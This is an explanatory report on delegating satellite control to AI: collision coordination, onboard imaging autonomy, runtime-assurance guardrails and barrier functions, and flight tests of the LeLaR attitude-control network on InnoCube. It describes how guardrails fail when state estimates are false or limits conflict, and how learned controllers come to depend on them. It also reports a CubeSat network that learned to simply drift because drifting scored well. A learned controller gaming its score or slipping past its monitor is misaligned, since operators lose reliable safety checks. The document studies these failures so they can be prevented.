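A well-known case from 2019 shows how people can fail at this kind of coordination. In late August, the US military warned that Aeolus, a European Space Agency (ESA) satellite that measured winds, would pass close to Starlink 44, a SpaceX satellite. The probability of collision was then about 1 in 50,000, and ESA and SpaceX agreed by email that neither had to move. Over the next few days, the estimate rose above 1 in 1,000. A bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the operator on duty from seeing the new messages, so ESA acted alone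 and raised Aeolus's orbit on 2 September, half a revolution before the closest approach.

The incident supports automation, because a message failed to reach a person. But the earlier emails had helped, because ESA learned from them that Starlink 44 would probably stay on its course. If Starlink 44 had moved by itself without announcing it, ESA's burn could have made a collision more likely.

SpaceX now manages encounters with satellites that cross its orbits partly by agreeing with their operators on who is responsible for moving at each stage. The other operator is responsible while the encounter is still far off, and SpaceX takes over nearer the closest approach. If the other operator does too little or nothing, SpaceX can still act. The two don't have to contact each other for each encounter. SpaceX says it coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months. Outside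 such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times. One Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, accounted for 1,809 Starlink manoeuvres, about ten a day.

The arrangement depends on each side knowing the other's plans. In October 2026, SpaceX named unshared trajectory data as the main collision hazard in low orbit, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026). The company said Starlink had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026 and only about half of their operators shared flight paths, as reported in WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). It counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months within four hours of an unannounced manoeuvre. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of "close". SpaceX also has an interest in the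 figure, because it wants the FCC to impose its reporting duties on every operator.

A Starlink satellite and a newly launched Chinese one passed about 200 metres apart in December 2025, according to a SpaceX executive quoted in Bug's *SpaceX-ov Starlink izbjegao je 300.000 sudara sa satelitima u 2025*. Operators can also disagree about whether one of them gave notice of a manoeuvre. TechRider reports that SpaceX said a spacecraft run by the Japanese company Astroscale had manoeuvred without notice, and that Astroscale replied that it had announced the manoeuvre beforehand.

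NASA and SpaceX have tried to automate coordination between satellite operators. NASA's Starling mission launched four small satellites in 2023 to test how a group can work together with little help from the ground. During a mission extension, NASA used them with Starlink to test traffic coordination between two fleets that are run by different organisations and can both manoeuvre autonomously. The software is meant to exchange planned trajectories, detect conflicts and settle which side will move. The trials involved one tiny fleet and two willing partners, so they tested the method more than its ability to solve the wider traffic problem. The method also can't help when an operator doesn't share its data.

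Adding more intelligence to one satellite doesn't solve this problem and could make it harder, because other operators need to predict what the satellite will do. A simple right-of-way rule that everyone knows may be safer than a learned planner that finds a slightly better burn that nobody else expects.

### Events that end before the ground can answer

Onboard decisions have a longer record in Earth observation, where a fire, a flood or a gap in the clouds can be over before the next ground pass. From 2003, NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite ran a program called the Autonomous Sciencecraft, developed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA research centre. Image-analysis software checked new pictures for changes such as an eruption or a flood. If it found one, planning software could drop a less important observation and schedule another look, and execution software turned the new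 plan into commands. Without the program, the satellite had to send the picture to Earth and wait for a new plan. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (He and Xu, 2026) describes this kind of work as an important precedent because the software both recognised valuable observations and changed what the satellite sent to Earth.

JPL has since shortened the cycle to between 60 and 90 seconds. In July 2025 it tested a system called Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized commercial satellite. According to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), the satellite tilts forward 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground about 500 kilometres ahead. While it tilts back, a program trained to identify clouds examines the picture, and planning software decides where to point the camera. The satellite then takes only the pictures that should be clear.

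No ordinary ground operation could keep up with this. At 7.5 kilometres per second, the satellite covers the 500 kilometres in 67 seconds, and a person would have to receive the picture, judge it and reply within that time. Clouds block the view up to two-thirds of the time, so in the worst case only one stored picture in three is useful. A perfect cloud detector would make all of them useful. However, JPL's announcement gives no measured improvement from the first flight and describes operational use on a science mission as the end goal.

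A 2026 test used a more advanced kind of AI but gave it no more authority. The company Loft Orbital launched the YAM-9 satellite in November 2025, according to its *YAM-9* (2025). On 16 April 2026, researchers from JPL and Loft used the satellite to run Google's Gemma 3, a vision-language model, which is a neural network that takes in both pictures and text. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), their preprint, says this was, to their knowledge, the first onboard demonstration of its kind. The model sorted each scene into a category, described it in words and answered operators' questions. To make it look for something new, operators sent a sentence in plain English instead of new software.

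The model correctly classified 88.16% of 7,960 test images on the ground. The team had processed only two live captures in orbit when ScienceAlert's *This AI satellite can identify what it sees from space* covered the test. The researchers had not tried prompts designed to mislead the model, and they asked readers to treat the work as a feasibility result. The two captures show that the software can run on the satellite's computer, but they are too few to estimate how often it will be right.

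JPL plans to demonstrate the use of such software to let one observation trigger another without involvement from the ground. In June, Loft Orbital (2026) announced an agreement to host the demonstrations, starting that month and continuing on future satellites in 2027 and 2028.

Language models are still too slow for some parts of satellite control. In a ground test on a small computer of the kind a satellite might carry, He and Xu's language-model agent took an average of 29 seconds to analyse one image and report on it, of which the image detector needed less than one. *Payload Operation Using On-Board Vision Language* (2026) reports that another team cut the response time of a vision-language model to under two seconds with a power supply of about 15 watts. Both systems are fast enough to plan the next picture but too slow for attitude control, which needs a new command several times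 a second. He and Xu's agent completed all 20 of its single-image trials, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, and they do not claim that the agent is ready to fly.

### Losses that began on the ground

Supporters of delegation also point to spacecraft that people have lost or nearly lost by sending the wrong commands. In late August 1988, Soviet controllers sent a faulty set of commands to Phobos 1, a probe on its way to Mars. The mistake, reportedly a single missing character, switched off the thrusters that controlled the probe's attitude. The probe slowly turned away from the Sun and its batteries ran down. Controllers tried to contact it on 2 September but got no response, and they never recovered it.

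SOHO, a solar observatory that ESA and NASA run together, came close to the same end in June 1998. Engineers had changed the command sequences for routine gyroscope work. One mistake made a gyroscope exaggerate the spacecraft's rotation, which triggered an automatic emergency mode. Another left a second gyroscope, which that mode needed, switched off. Operators corrected the first mistake but did not notice the second. When the two gyroscopes disagreed, the operators concluded that the working one was faulty and turned it off. The thrusters then responded to a false reading and spun the spacecraft until its solar panels no longer faced the Sun. Contact ended on 25 June, and engineers did not get SOHO pointing properly again until September.

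In both cases, the spacecraft executed commands that its own condition should have ruled out. A simple onboard rule, such as requiring a second confirmation before disabling attitude control during the cruise, might have saved Phobos 1. SOHO needed a check that the gyroscope in use was switched on. Neither remedy requires a neural network. The cases are good evidence for letting a satellite reject some commands, which is a narrower authority than letting it choose its own.

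They also don't give an error rate for human operators. Calculating one would require the number of commands that people sent correctly as well as the number of disasters, and a comparison with AI would require the same figures for an AI system doing the same work. Nobody has the AI figures, because AI has done so little of this work in orbit.

### From choosing pictures to firing thrusters

Starlink's software moves satellites more than a thousand times a day by following published rules, and neural networks have helped choose what other satellites photograph. Neither record includes a neural network that decides when to fire a thruster.

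Labeling images can tolerate a much higher error rate than controlling burns. An accuracy of 88% on 7,960 images means about 940 wrong labels. A scientist may accept that if the alternative is to store hundreds of useless pictures, but no operator could accept a system that got one burn in eight wrong. An imaging mistake also usually affects only that picture, while a bad burn changes every later position of the satellite and may put it on course for an object it would have missed.

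Cloud detection is also easier to check than collision avoidance. An analyst can look at an image to see whether the cloud was there, and engineers can use thousands of such checks to improve the detector. After an avoidance manoeuvre, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Real collisions are so rare that a learned controller would have to get nearly all its experience of them from simulation.

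Some of the imaging evidence applies beyond imaging. It shows that commercial AI processors can work in orbit, and that a planner can turn a network's output into a timetable the satellite can follow. Dynamic Targeting turns the whole satellite, so it affects more than the payload. But turning a healthy satellite towards a clear patch of ground does not show that a network would choose well if a gyroscope were failing or the satellite's position data were false.

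The argument from scale supports automation more strongly than it supports AI, and Starlink suggests that fixed rules can supply much of what a large fleet needs. Supporters of AI have to find critical decisions that are too quick or too numerous for people and too varied for rules. Plausible candidates include recovering from a fault that nobody anticipated and choosing a burn that must avoid many objects at once. But the variety that prevents engineers from writing complete rules for such situations will also make it hard to write a complete set of tests.

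## The case for delegating within enforced limits

Engineers who take the middle position accept that nobody can test a learned controller in every situation it might meet, so they rely on runtime assurance. They place a simpler, thoroughly verified program, called a guardrail, between the controller and the thrusters or reaction wheels. The guardrail can change or block any command that would break a stated limit.

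Safety limits can be much easier to check than the neural network they constrain. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, timed a network trained to fly one satellite around another and inspect it. The network has about 70,000 adjustable parameters, based on the dimensions they give. Its safety limits are six inequalities, and an engineer can work out on paper what each one permits.

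A guardrail doesn't depend on how the controller reaches its decisions, so it can check a neural network, a conventional program or a person. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Georgia Tech in which people steered a mock satellite with a joystick while a guardrail kept the satellite's sensor out of a forbidden cone.

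In principle, runtime assurance reduces the number of trials that the AI itself needs. Suppose a controller requests a dangerous command in one approach out of 100, and the guardrail misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, one approach in 100,000 goes wrong. The two rates can't be multiplied this way when a single cause can make both fail. For example, a false position can lead the controller to request the wrong command and the guardrail to approve it. The value of a guardrail depends heavily on how often such shared failures happen.

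### One control cycle, step by step

A guardrail goes through the same steps each time the controller issues a command, which may be several times a second.

The monitor reads the state estimate and the requested command, and calculates where the command would take the satellite.

A decision rule compares the result with the limits. It must also check that the satellite can stay within them. A satellite one metre outside a forbidden zone and heading for it at one metre per second has broken no limit, but its thrusters may be too weak to stop it in time. Engineers therefore define a smaller region, the safe set, containing only the states from which the satellite can go on obeying every limit. The rule approves a command if the command keeps the satellite inside the safe set.

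If the command fails this test, the guardrail either sends a milder version of it or hands over to a backup controller, a simple program that engineers have verified separately. When one satellite is inspecting another, a good backup steers it into a parking orbit, an elliptical path around the other satellite that needs no fuel to maintain. Some backups only prevent the violation, while others, such as a rule-based controller, can also finish the mission.

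The last step is returning control to the ordinary controller. An unlatched guardrail does this as soon as the controller's requests are safe again, while a latched one leaves the backup in charge until a stated condition holds, such as an operator's approval. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) arranges these responses as a series of four plans. Plan A is the ordinary controller. Plan B corrects individual commands and is unlatched. Plan C latches to a backup if a fault undermines Plan B or an operator wants to pause and investigate. Plan D acts immediately to prevent the loss of the satellite.

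Safe mode is an example of Plan D, and *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* calls it a rudimentary form of runtime assurance. Plans B and C can prevent a violation without stopping the mission.

### Four kinds of guardrail

Guardrails differ in how they recognise a dangerous command and in how they respond to it.

An explicit monitor uses a formula for the safe set. It needs little computing, but for a satellite with complicated motion and many limits, engineers may be unable to find a formula, or may find only one that forbids a lot of safe behaviour. A predictive monitor, usually called an implicit monitor, needs no formula because it simulates the path the satellite would follow if the backup controller took over. As long as that path stays within the limits, the backup controller can still keep the satellite safe. The simulation covers a finite time, so the guarantee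 lasts only that long unless the path ends somewhere permanently safe, such as a parking orbit.

A switching guardrail replaces the whole command with the backup's, while a filtering guardrail changes the command as little as possible. Switching is simpler, but filtering interferes less and handles several limits at once better.

Dunlap and colleagues compared all four combinations in a docking simulation. A 12-kilogram satellite with one-newton thrusters started 9.85 kilometres from its target, flown by an aggressive conventional controller that did not account for speed limits. All four guardrails enforced two such limits. The first was a maximum of 10 metres per second along each axis. The second was a limit on total speed that fell as the satellite approached the target, to about 0.6 metres per second at 100 metres. The table gives the guardrails' average computing times over 100 simulations,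 relative to the fastest.

| Monitoring | Response | Computing time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Switching | 1.00 | Intervened at the limit |
| Explicit | Filtering | 3.25 | Began to correct early and never reached the limit |
| Predictive | Switching | 11.31 | Switched rapidly back and forth between controller and backup |
| Predictive | Filtering | 13.33 | Looked the same as explicit filtering |

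They recommend explicit monitoring wherever engineers can define the safe set, and filtering for real operations if the computer is fast enough.

### Finding the closest safe command

Most of these filtering guardrails use a control barrier function. This is a formula, h, that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. To keep h from falling below zero, the guardrail limits how fast it can fall:

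dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows, so h is allowed to fall quickly deep inside the safe set but not at all at its edge. According to *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), h qualifies as a barrier function only if the actuators can deliver at least one command that meets the condition wherever the satellite is in the safe set.

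The guardrail then looks for the command u that is closest to the requested one:

minimise |u − u_requested|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for every limit

If the requested command already meets every condition, it passes unchanged.

As an invented example, suppose that a satellite is 100 metres from another and must stay at least 20 metres away until operators let it dock. It can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared, and it has 80 metres in which to stop. Ignoring orbital effects, the highest safe closing speed is

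v_max = √(2 × 0.01 × 80) ≈ 1.26 metres per second

The guardrail allows a request to close at 1.0 metre per second because the satellite would need only 50 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, the satellite would need 112.5 metres, so the guardrail blocks the request. A filter would reduce the requested speed to 1.26 metres per second, and a switching guardrail would hand control to the backup.

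The barrier function for this limit is h = v_max − v, where v is the closing speed and v_max changes with distance. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) uses a function of this form and also allows for the worst effect of orbital motion on braking, which reduces the available deceleration by about 6% with the paper's numbers.

The function slows the satellite gradually. At 1.0 metre per second, h is about 0.26. If engineers set α(h) to 0.05 × h per second, the condition limits the satellite's acceleration towards its target to about 0.005 metres per second squared. If the controller requests 0.01 metres per second squared, the acceleration is cut to about half that. Once the satellite reaches v_max, the condition requires full braking.

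Now suppose the satellite is 60 metres away, but its state estimate puts it at 100. The request for 1.0 metre per second still passes. The satellite needs 50 metres to stop but has only 40 before the forbidden zone.

If the error persists, the result is worse. A guardrail that acts only at the speed limit would allow 1.0 metre per second until the estimated distance fell to 70 metres, when the true distance would be 30 metres. Even if the satellite then braked fully, it would reach its target at about 0.6 metres per second. The guardrail would fail because it applied a correct formula to a wrong distance. DART's collision-avoidance function failed for a similar reason.

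### Evidence from simulations

In the 2023 inspection study, Dunlap and colleagues tested whether guardrails could enforce many limits at once. They ran 2,000 simulations from different starting points, in which five small satellites circled a sixth under limits on separation, speed, distance and pointing near the Sun. The five satellites also had to stay on paths that would avoid a collision for 500 seconds if their thrusters failed. The controllers issued no commands, so only the guardrails acted.

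A single guardrail controlling all five satellites kept them within every limit in all 2,000 runs. When each satellite had its own guardrail, with no information about what the others would do, 181 runs failed, a success rate of 90.95%. All 181 failures involved a rule that a satellite's sensor must not face the Sun if it turned towards a neighbour. Each guardrail was designed on the assumption that it could use full thrust to obey this rule, but other limits sometimes required thrust in a different direction. When the researchers removed the rule, the separate guardrails also succeeded in every run.

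The study also found that a filter could not enforce a cap on fuel use, because the cap would stop the guardrail from firing the thrusters to avoid a collision. The researchers instead used a latched switch that sent the satellite to a parking orbit while it still had enough of its fuel allowance to get there. The switch worked in a 7,000-second simulation with a deliberately wasteful controller.

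These results are good evidence that the mathematics works when the satellite's position estimate is accurate and its thrusters perform as expected. By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 0.15%, and that bound applies only to the conditions simulated. Neither the docking study nor the inspection study used a learned controller, but this matters less because a controller designed to break the limits is a demanding test of a guardrail.

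Learned controllers can also become dependent on a guardrail if they train with it switched on. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers with different guardrails, scoring rules and learning algorithms, repeating each combination from ten random starting points. They tested every controller 100 times, with and without its guardrail, and concluded that training with a guardrail always carries a risk of dependence. If the guardrail corrects every dangerous command and the score doesn't suffer, nothing in the training steers the network towards producing safe commands by itself. Such a controller could be especially dangerous if the guardrail later failed. The Air Force programme addressed this by lowering the score each time the guardrail intervened.

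Hamilton and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier claims about safe reinforcement learning methods. Almost all the reported improvements disappeared when they compared the methods under equal conditions, which is a reason for caution about single studies in this field.

Computing time looks like a smaller obstacle. Dunlap and colleagues ran networks and guardrails on three commercial processors and one radiation-tolerant processor. A network with an explicit filter produced a safe command in under 20 milliseconds. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* reports a maximum computing time well below two milliseconds for most guardrail configurations. Both would be fast enough for a controller that issues ten commands a second, which has 100 milliseconds for each.

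The same programme flew drones along scaled-down satellite paths to expose the controllers to real disturbances and noisy measurements. It reports that the controllers kept performing their tasks and stayed within their limits, but gives no failure rate. Outside the space industry, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes barrier functions on an F-16 test jet. Evidence from orbit is only beginning to appear, from the Safety Cage on the German satellite InnoCube and an Air Force Research Laboratory test in shadow mode. Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrail results from their CubeSat flight to a later paper.

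### Glass Box at Orbit

Some proposals would extend guardrails from motion to everything an onboard AI does. Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, a preprint, describe a program that would check every action an AI proposes against six conditions:

- The solar panels must supply at least half a watt more than the satellite uses.
- The temperature must be between −20 and 70 degrees Celsius.
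- The action must keep the probability of a collision below 1 in 10,000.
- The battery must hold more than 20% of its charge.
- The risk of radiation errors must be below a set level.
- The network's output must not be too uncertain.

The program would approve the action, block it, or flag it. If it flagged the action, it would substitute a safe default and report the action to operators. The preprint calls the conditions a constitution, a term borrowed from a method of training language models to follow written principles.

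Barma and colleagues report using two automated verification tools to check seven further rules about sequences of events, such as one that keeps the satellite in safe mode until recovery is confirmed. The rest of their work is design and analysis. They present no measurements from a satellite or a flight processor and leave their timing results to another paper, so they have not yet supported their claim that each check takes less than ten milliseconds.

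They also offer a proof that checking time grows only with the number of conditions, whatever the size of the network. This is true of the comparisons themselves, but the proof leaves out the time needed to measure the network's uncertainty. The satellite must run the network 20 times to measure it, and a larger network takes longer to run.

The worked example contains a more serious mistake. A satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow. Its panels produce 4.20 watts and it uses 3.70. The AI proposes a wildfire analysis that would raise consumption to 4.22 watts, and the program correctly flags the request. It then delays the analysis by six minutes, supposedly until after the eclipse. By then the satellite would be three minutes into the shadow, with no solar power. An eclipse in low orbit typically lasts about half an hour. The example shows that engineers have to verify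 the substitute action as carefully as the limit that triggers it.

The battery condition has a similar weakness, because it checks only the current charge, not whether the charge will last. A satellite with 21% charge and strong sunlight could pass all six conditions one minute before entering eclipse. A predictive monitor would simulate the eclipse before approving the action. *Glass Box at Orbit* proposes what a guardrail might check, but there is no evidence yet that such a guardrail would protect a satellite.

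### Where guardrails fall short

A guardrail enforces only the limits that someone wrote down. The Air Force programme used a hazard analysis to set limits covering collisions, speed, pointing, communication, temperature, battery charge and fuel. Such an analysis can miss a hazard, as DART's did.

Supporters reply that engineers need to list only the outcomes to avoid, which are far fewer than their possible causes. A minimum separation limit, for example, applies whether a bad command came from poor training or a software bug. Hobbs and colleagues would also add a watchdog that could prompt a switch to a simpler controller in unfamiliar conditions, even when no limit is near. The reply is good for physical hazards but weaker for hazards that depend on other people, such as a burn that obeys every onboard limit but breaks an agreement about which satellite will move.

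Engineers usually allow for wrong estimates by adding a margin. If they can show that the distance error in the docking example never exceeds 40 metres, the guardrail can treat an estimated 100 metres as 60. The speed limit then falls to 0.89 metres per second, so the guardrail no longer allows 1.0. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) develops guarantees that account for both estimation error and limited thrust. Such guarantees hold only while the error stays within its assumed bound, and DART's error had grown well beyond 40 metres by the time it hit its target.

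A satellite may have no safe backup when it is a few metres from another. Switching off its thrusters could let it drift into its target, and it may lack the time or thrust to reach a parking orbit. Supporters would plan approaches so that a satellite without thrust drifts past. Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, turned European Space Agency guidelines into barrier functions for catching a tumbling object, including a cone-shaped approach corridor and limits on rotation. They report safe operation in simulations at various tumbling rates. But docking and capture end in contact, so the satellite cannot stay clear of the target throughout. In the last few metres, a guardrail can at least make the contact gentle, as in the docking study, where the speed limit falls to 0.2 metres per second at the target.

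Limits can also conflict, as they did in the 181 failed inspection runs, leaving the filter with no command that satisfies them all. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that this can happen when safety limits conflict with what the actuators can deliver. In theory, a valid barrier function prevents this, but finding one is generally difficult, according to *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025). Mousavi and colleagues offer tests that show in advance where a solution exists, but only for systems with linear equations of motion.

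Another reply is to decide beforehand which limits matter most. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) combine nine limits on motion, pointing, temperature and power. When their filter can't satisfy them all, it can relax some of them, with a penalty for doing so. An operator might let the spacecraft point briefly at the Sun to avoid a collision, for example. This is sensible, but the filter then no longer guarantees every limit.

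An overly cautious guardrail may reject safe commands, and one that wrongly blocked a collision-avoidance burn would create the danger it was meant to prevent. Interventions can also disrupt the controller. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) describes an aircraft whose filter kept the pitch rate within its limits but changed the behavior of the whole control loop, so engineers could no longer guarantee how much error or disturbance the loop would tolerate. The paper instead proposes a barrier function that uses a model of the whole loop.

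Supporters also try to make interventions rare. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) places an optional filter behind a controller that already plans within the limits, so the filter changes a command only if the plan fails to stay within them. Latching can stop a guardrail from switching rapidly back and forth, but it makes the interruption longer.

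Finally, a guardrail can correct only the commands it has access to. Different companies may supply different layers of a satellite's control system, and the AI may be allowed to choose only waypoints or attitudes, as in the CubeSat test by Hobbs and colleagues. A guardrail at that level can switch to a backup or change the target it passes down, but it can't directly limit the torque or speed the lower layers use to reach that target. It therefore needs a wide margin and will intervene more often than necessary. Hobbs and colleagues recommend access to the lower layers, where a filter can enforce several limits with smaller corrections. An operator can ask for that access when ordering a new satellite, but may not be able to add it to one already in orbit.

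## Whether tests and proofs on the ground predict behaviour in orbit

A guardrail can block some dangerous commands, but an operator still needs to know whether the controller will work. Nearly all the evidence comes from the ground, where engineers train the controller in simulation and test it on copies of the satellite's equipment. That evidence is useful only if the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the real spacecraft, is small or at least predictable.

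No neural network had controlled a satellite's attitude in orbit until late 2025, so nobody had measured how well ground results predicted such a network's behaviour there. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier European project had planned to try this on the satellite OPS-SAT but kept full AI control to simulation and ground tests. The paper's own controller, also called LeLaR, flew in October 2025, and a US Air Force network flew later.

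### How a network learns to point a satellite

LeLaR controls InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram CubeSat that the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin and launched in January 2025. Once a second, its neural network receives 39 numbers describing how far the satellite is from its target attitude, how fast it is turning, the speeds of its three reaction wheels and the magnetic field around it. Most come in pairs, one current and one from a second earlier, so the network can respond to changes. The numbers pass through three layers of 64 nodes each, and the network outputs a torque command for each wheel.

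The team trained the network by reinforcement learning. The scoring formula gave the most points for staying within about one degree of the target, fewer for moving closer, and a penalty for moving away. A later version also penalised abrupt commands and rotation faster than 10 degrees per second. The last stage of training alone took a billion steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight.

A poorly chosen score can produce a useless controller. In *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Whitney and Melville (2025) trained a network for a CubeSat called LIME to choose between drifting, turning the solar panels to the Sun and slowing the reaction wheels. They rewarded it for the share of time the simulated satellite survived. Its choices looked random when the battery was nearly empty or the wheels were near their limit. They then made the simulation harsher, with a smaller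 battery and lower wheel limits, but the network chose to drift almost regardless of the satellite's condition, probably because a drifting satellite still survived often enough in the simulation to score well.

### Why training may not carry over

Neural networks tend to do well in situations between their training examples and badly in situations beyond them. Training does not correct a network's commands for conditions it did not cover.

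*Feasibility of Deep Reinforcement Learning for the real-time attitude control* (Pérez-Muñoz, López-García and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of problem in a simulation of UPMSat-2, a Spanish satellite that uses magnetic coils to keep itself spinning steadily. One early controller brought all three axes to the right speed but could no longer hold the spin rate after about 10,000 seconds, a failure that a shorter test would have missed. Its training runs had lasted 8,000 seconds and had started from slower rotation than the test. The final controller also trained on 8,000-second runs but held its speed for all 30,000 seconds of the test, so the length of the runs alone can't explain the failure.

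Engineers try to prevent such failures by varying the simulation from run to run, a technique called domain randomisation. Djebko and colleagues varied InnoCube's resistance to turning by 15% on each axis, although their best estimate was within 2.5% of the original design figure. They measured sensor noise in a cooled vacuum chamber and increased it by a fifth in training. They also started some runs with the satellite rotating at up to 5 degrees per second on each axis.

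The variation helped when the team changed its plan. InnoCube was more magnetic than expected, so the Earth's field kept twisting it. The team intended to cancel this effect with two sets of coils, then decided that running both was too risky. One set could cancel only about three-quarters of the magnetism on the worst axis. The network had trained with cancellation errors of up to 25%, which was just enough to cover the shortfall.

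Domain randomisation works only for quantities that engineers think to vary. Varying DART's mass or orbit in simulation, for example, would not have revealed the false velocity from its GPS receiver.

### What each stage of testing adds

Engineers therefore test a controller in stages, replacing more of the simulation with real equipment each time. They start with simple simulations, which need so little computing that they can be run thousands of times. Hobbs and colleagues also used stress testing, in which software searches for the conditions most likely to make the controller fail. More detailed simulations then add effects such as the limits of the reaction wheels.

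In a processor-in-the-loop test, the controller runs on a flight computer or a similar one while a second computer simulates the satellite. Unlike a test with pre-recorded data, this lets errors build up as they would in flight. The test can also show whether the controller is fast enough. UPMSat-2's controller has 100 milliseconds to calculate each command. Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues ran their network thousands of times on a small processor and measured an average maximum of 9.72 milliseconds. They also analysed the program's longest possible path, which gave an upper limit of 73.9 milliseconds. The real worst case probably lies between the two. Both meet the deadline, although the calculated limit assumes that no other task interrupts the network.

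Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real components, which can expose a command with the wrong sign or a late message. Hobbs and colleagues used a copy of their CubeSat's attitude-control board to drive real reaction wheels, but they did not measure the force the wheels produced or introduce faults in the wheels and sensors. Their tests therefore gave little evidence of how the controller would cope with failing equipment.

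Some errors appear only in orbit. Whitney and Melville ran their network aboard LIME in shadow mode, feeding it live telemetry without letting it command the satellite. After launch, they found that the telemetry columns were not in the order the network expected, so wheel speeds arrived in the wrong places. Some of the units also differed from those in the simulator. Their work with a ground copy of the satellite had not revealed these errors. They were harmless in shadow mode, but a network in control could have mistaken another quantity for a wheel speed and acted on it.

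Shadow mode can't show whether a controller works, because the controller's commands have no effect on the satellite. A network whose commands each look sensible might still repeatedly overshoot its target once the satellite follows them. To rule this out, an operator eventually has to let the network control the satellite.

### LeLaR in orbit

On 30 October 2025, the Würzburg team let the LeLaR network turn the InnoCube satellite during a ground pass. The satellite was rotating slowly and pointed about 149 degrees away from its target. The network brought it to within one degree of the target on every axis in 114 seconds and kept it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording.

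This task was harder than the training because operators had tightened the satellite's safety limits before the flight, and software capped the wheels' acceleration at about 15% of what the network could use in simulation. The team later trained the network further with tighter limits and flew the new version in December.

On 17 December, the new version made seven turns in one session. The first started from whatever attitude the satellite had at the time, and the other six were all the same 120-degree turn. The team later simulated the same turns for comparison. InnoCube's ordinary controller, which uses a short conventional formula, had attempted the same sequence two days earlier. The table shows how long each took to get within one degree of the target on every axis and stay there for at least 15 seconds.

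| Turn | LeLaR in orbit | LeLaR in simulation | Ordinary controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 s | 14 s | Did not settle |
| 2 | 92 s | 38 s | Did not settle |
| 3 | 66 s | 38 s | 66 s |
| 4 | 44 s | 36 s | Did not settle |
| 5 | 96 s | 38 s | 72 s |
| 6 | 74 s | 38 s | 74 s |
| 7 | 44 s | 36 s | Did not settle |

The simulation predicted the final pointing well but the settling time badly. After settling, the average error on each axis was at most 0.13 degrees in orbit, compared with 0.17 in simulation. The six identical turns took an average of 69 seconds in orbit, nearly twice as long as in simulation. The times in orbit also varied by a factor of more than two, whereas the simulated times differed by only two seconds, the interval between telemetry readings.

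The delay may not matter to an operator who only wants a steady camera, but it matters more if a satellite has to turn before its battery runs down or a target passes out of view. In those cases, relying on the simulated times would have been dangerous because they were too short.

The reaction wheels probably caused much of the delay. After being switched on, a wheel might not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, and this time varied. At low speeds, a wheel sometimes failed to respond, and then its speed jumped. The speed readings also contained false spikes, one of them about 185 revolutions per minute. The simulator modelled none of this. On 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond to commands for several seconds, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle.

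The team could have added these faults to the simulator and retrained the network, but instead they tested whether the existing network could handle them. It could, which is good evidence that a network can tolerate some faults that were absent from its training. Feedback helps explain this result, because the network measures the remaining error every second and issues a new command, so a wheel that responds late slows the turn but doesn't prevent it. A conventional feedback controller has the same advantage. The faults were also temporary, so the flights do not show what LeLaR would do if a wheel stopped permanently.

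In a further test on 15 December, LeLaR completed six different turns in 52 to 124 seconds. The ordinary controller met the one-degree standard on only two of those six turns and three of the seven in the table. It met the standard on every turn only when the team relaxed the limit to 1.8 degrees for the seven repeated turns and 2 degrees for the six different ones.

This doesn't show that neural networks point satellites better than conventional controllers. InnoCube's most demanding planned task required an accuracy of only 17 degrees. The designers tuned its conventional controller by hand, and nobody retuned it after launch. The conventional controller also moved the satellite more smoothly than the neural network did. Djebko and colleagues use the conventional controller as a reference for how the satellite normally behaves, and do not claim that LeLaR should replace established control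 methods.

The accuracy figures also depend on the satellite's gyroscopes. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the team calculated its attitude by adding up gyroscope readings from the start of each turn. If a gyroscope reads 0.02 degrees per second too high, roughly the error that ground tests found on one axis, the satellite drifts by 2 degrees in 100 seconds while its telemetry still shows perfect pointing. The team corrected for gyroscope errors, but any that remained would not appear in the results. The flights therefore show that LeLaR can follow the satellite's attitude estimate, but they provide no independent measurement of where the satellite was pointing.

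Thirteen successful turns in the two main tests are also too few to show high reliability. They are compatible with a failure rate of about 20%, even if every turn counts as an independent trial.

### The Safety Cage, and why switching off was safe

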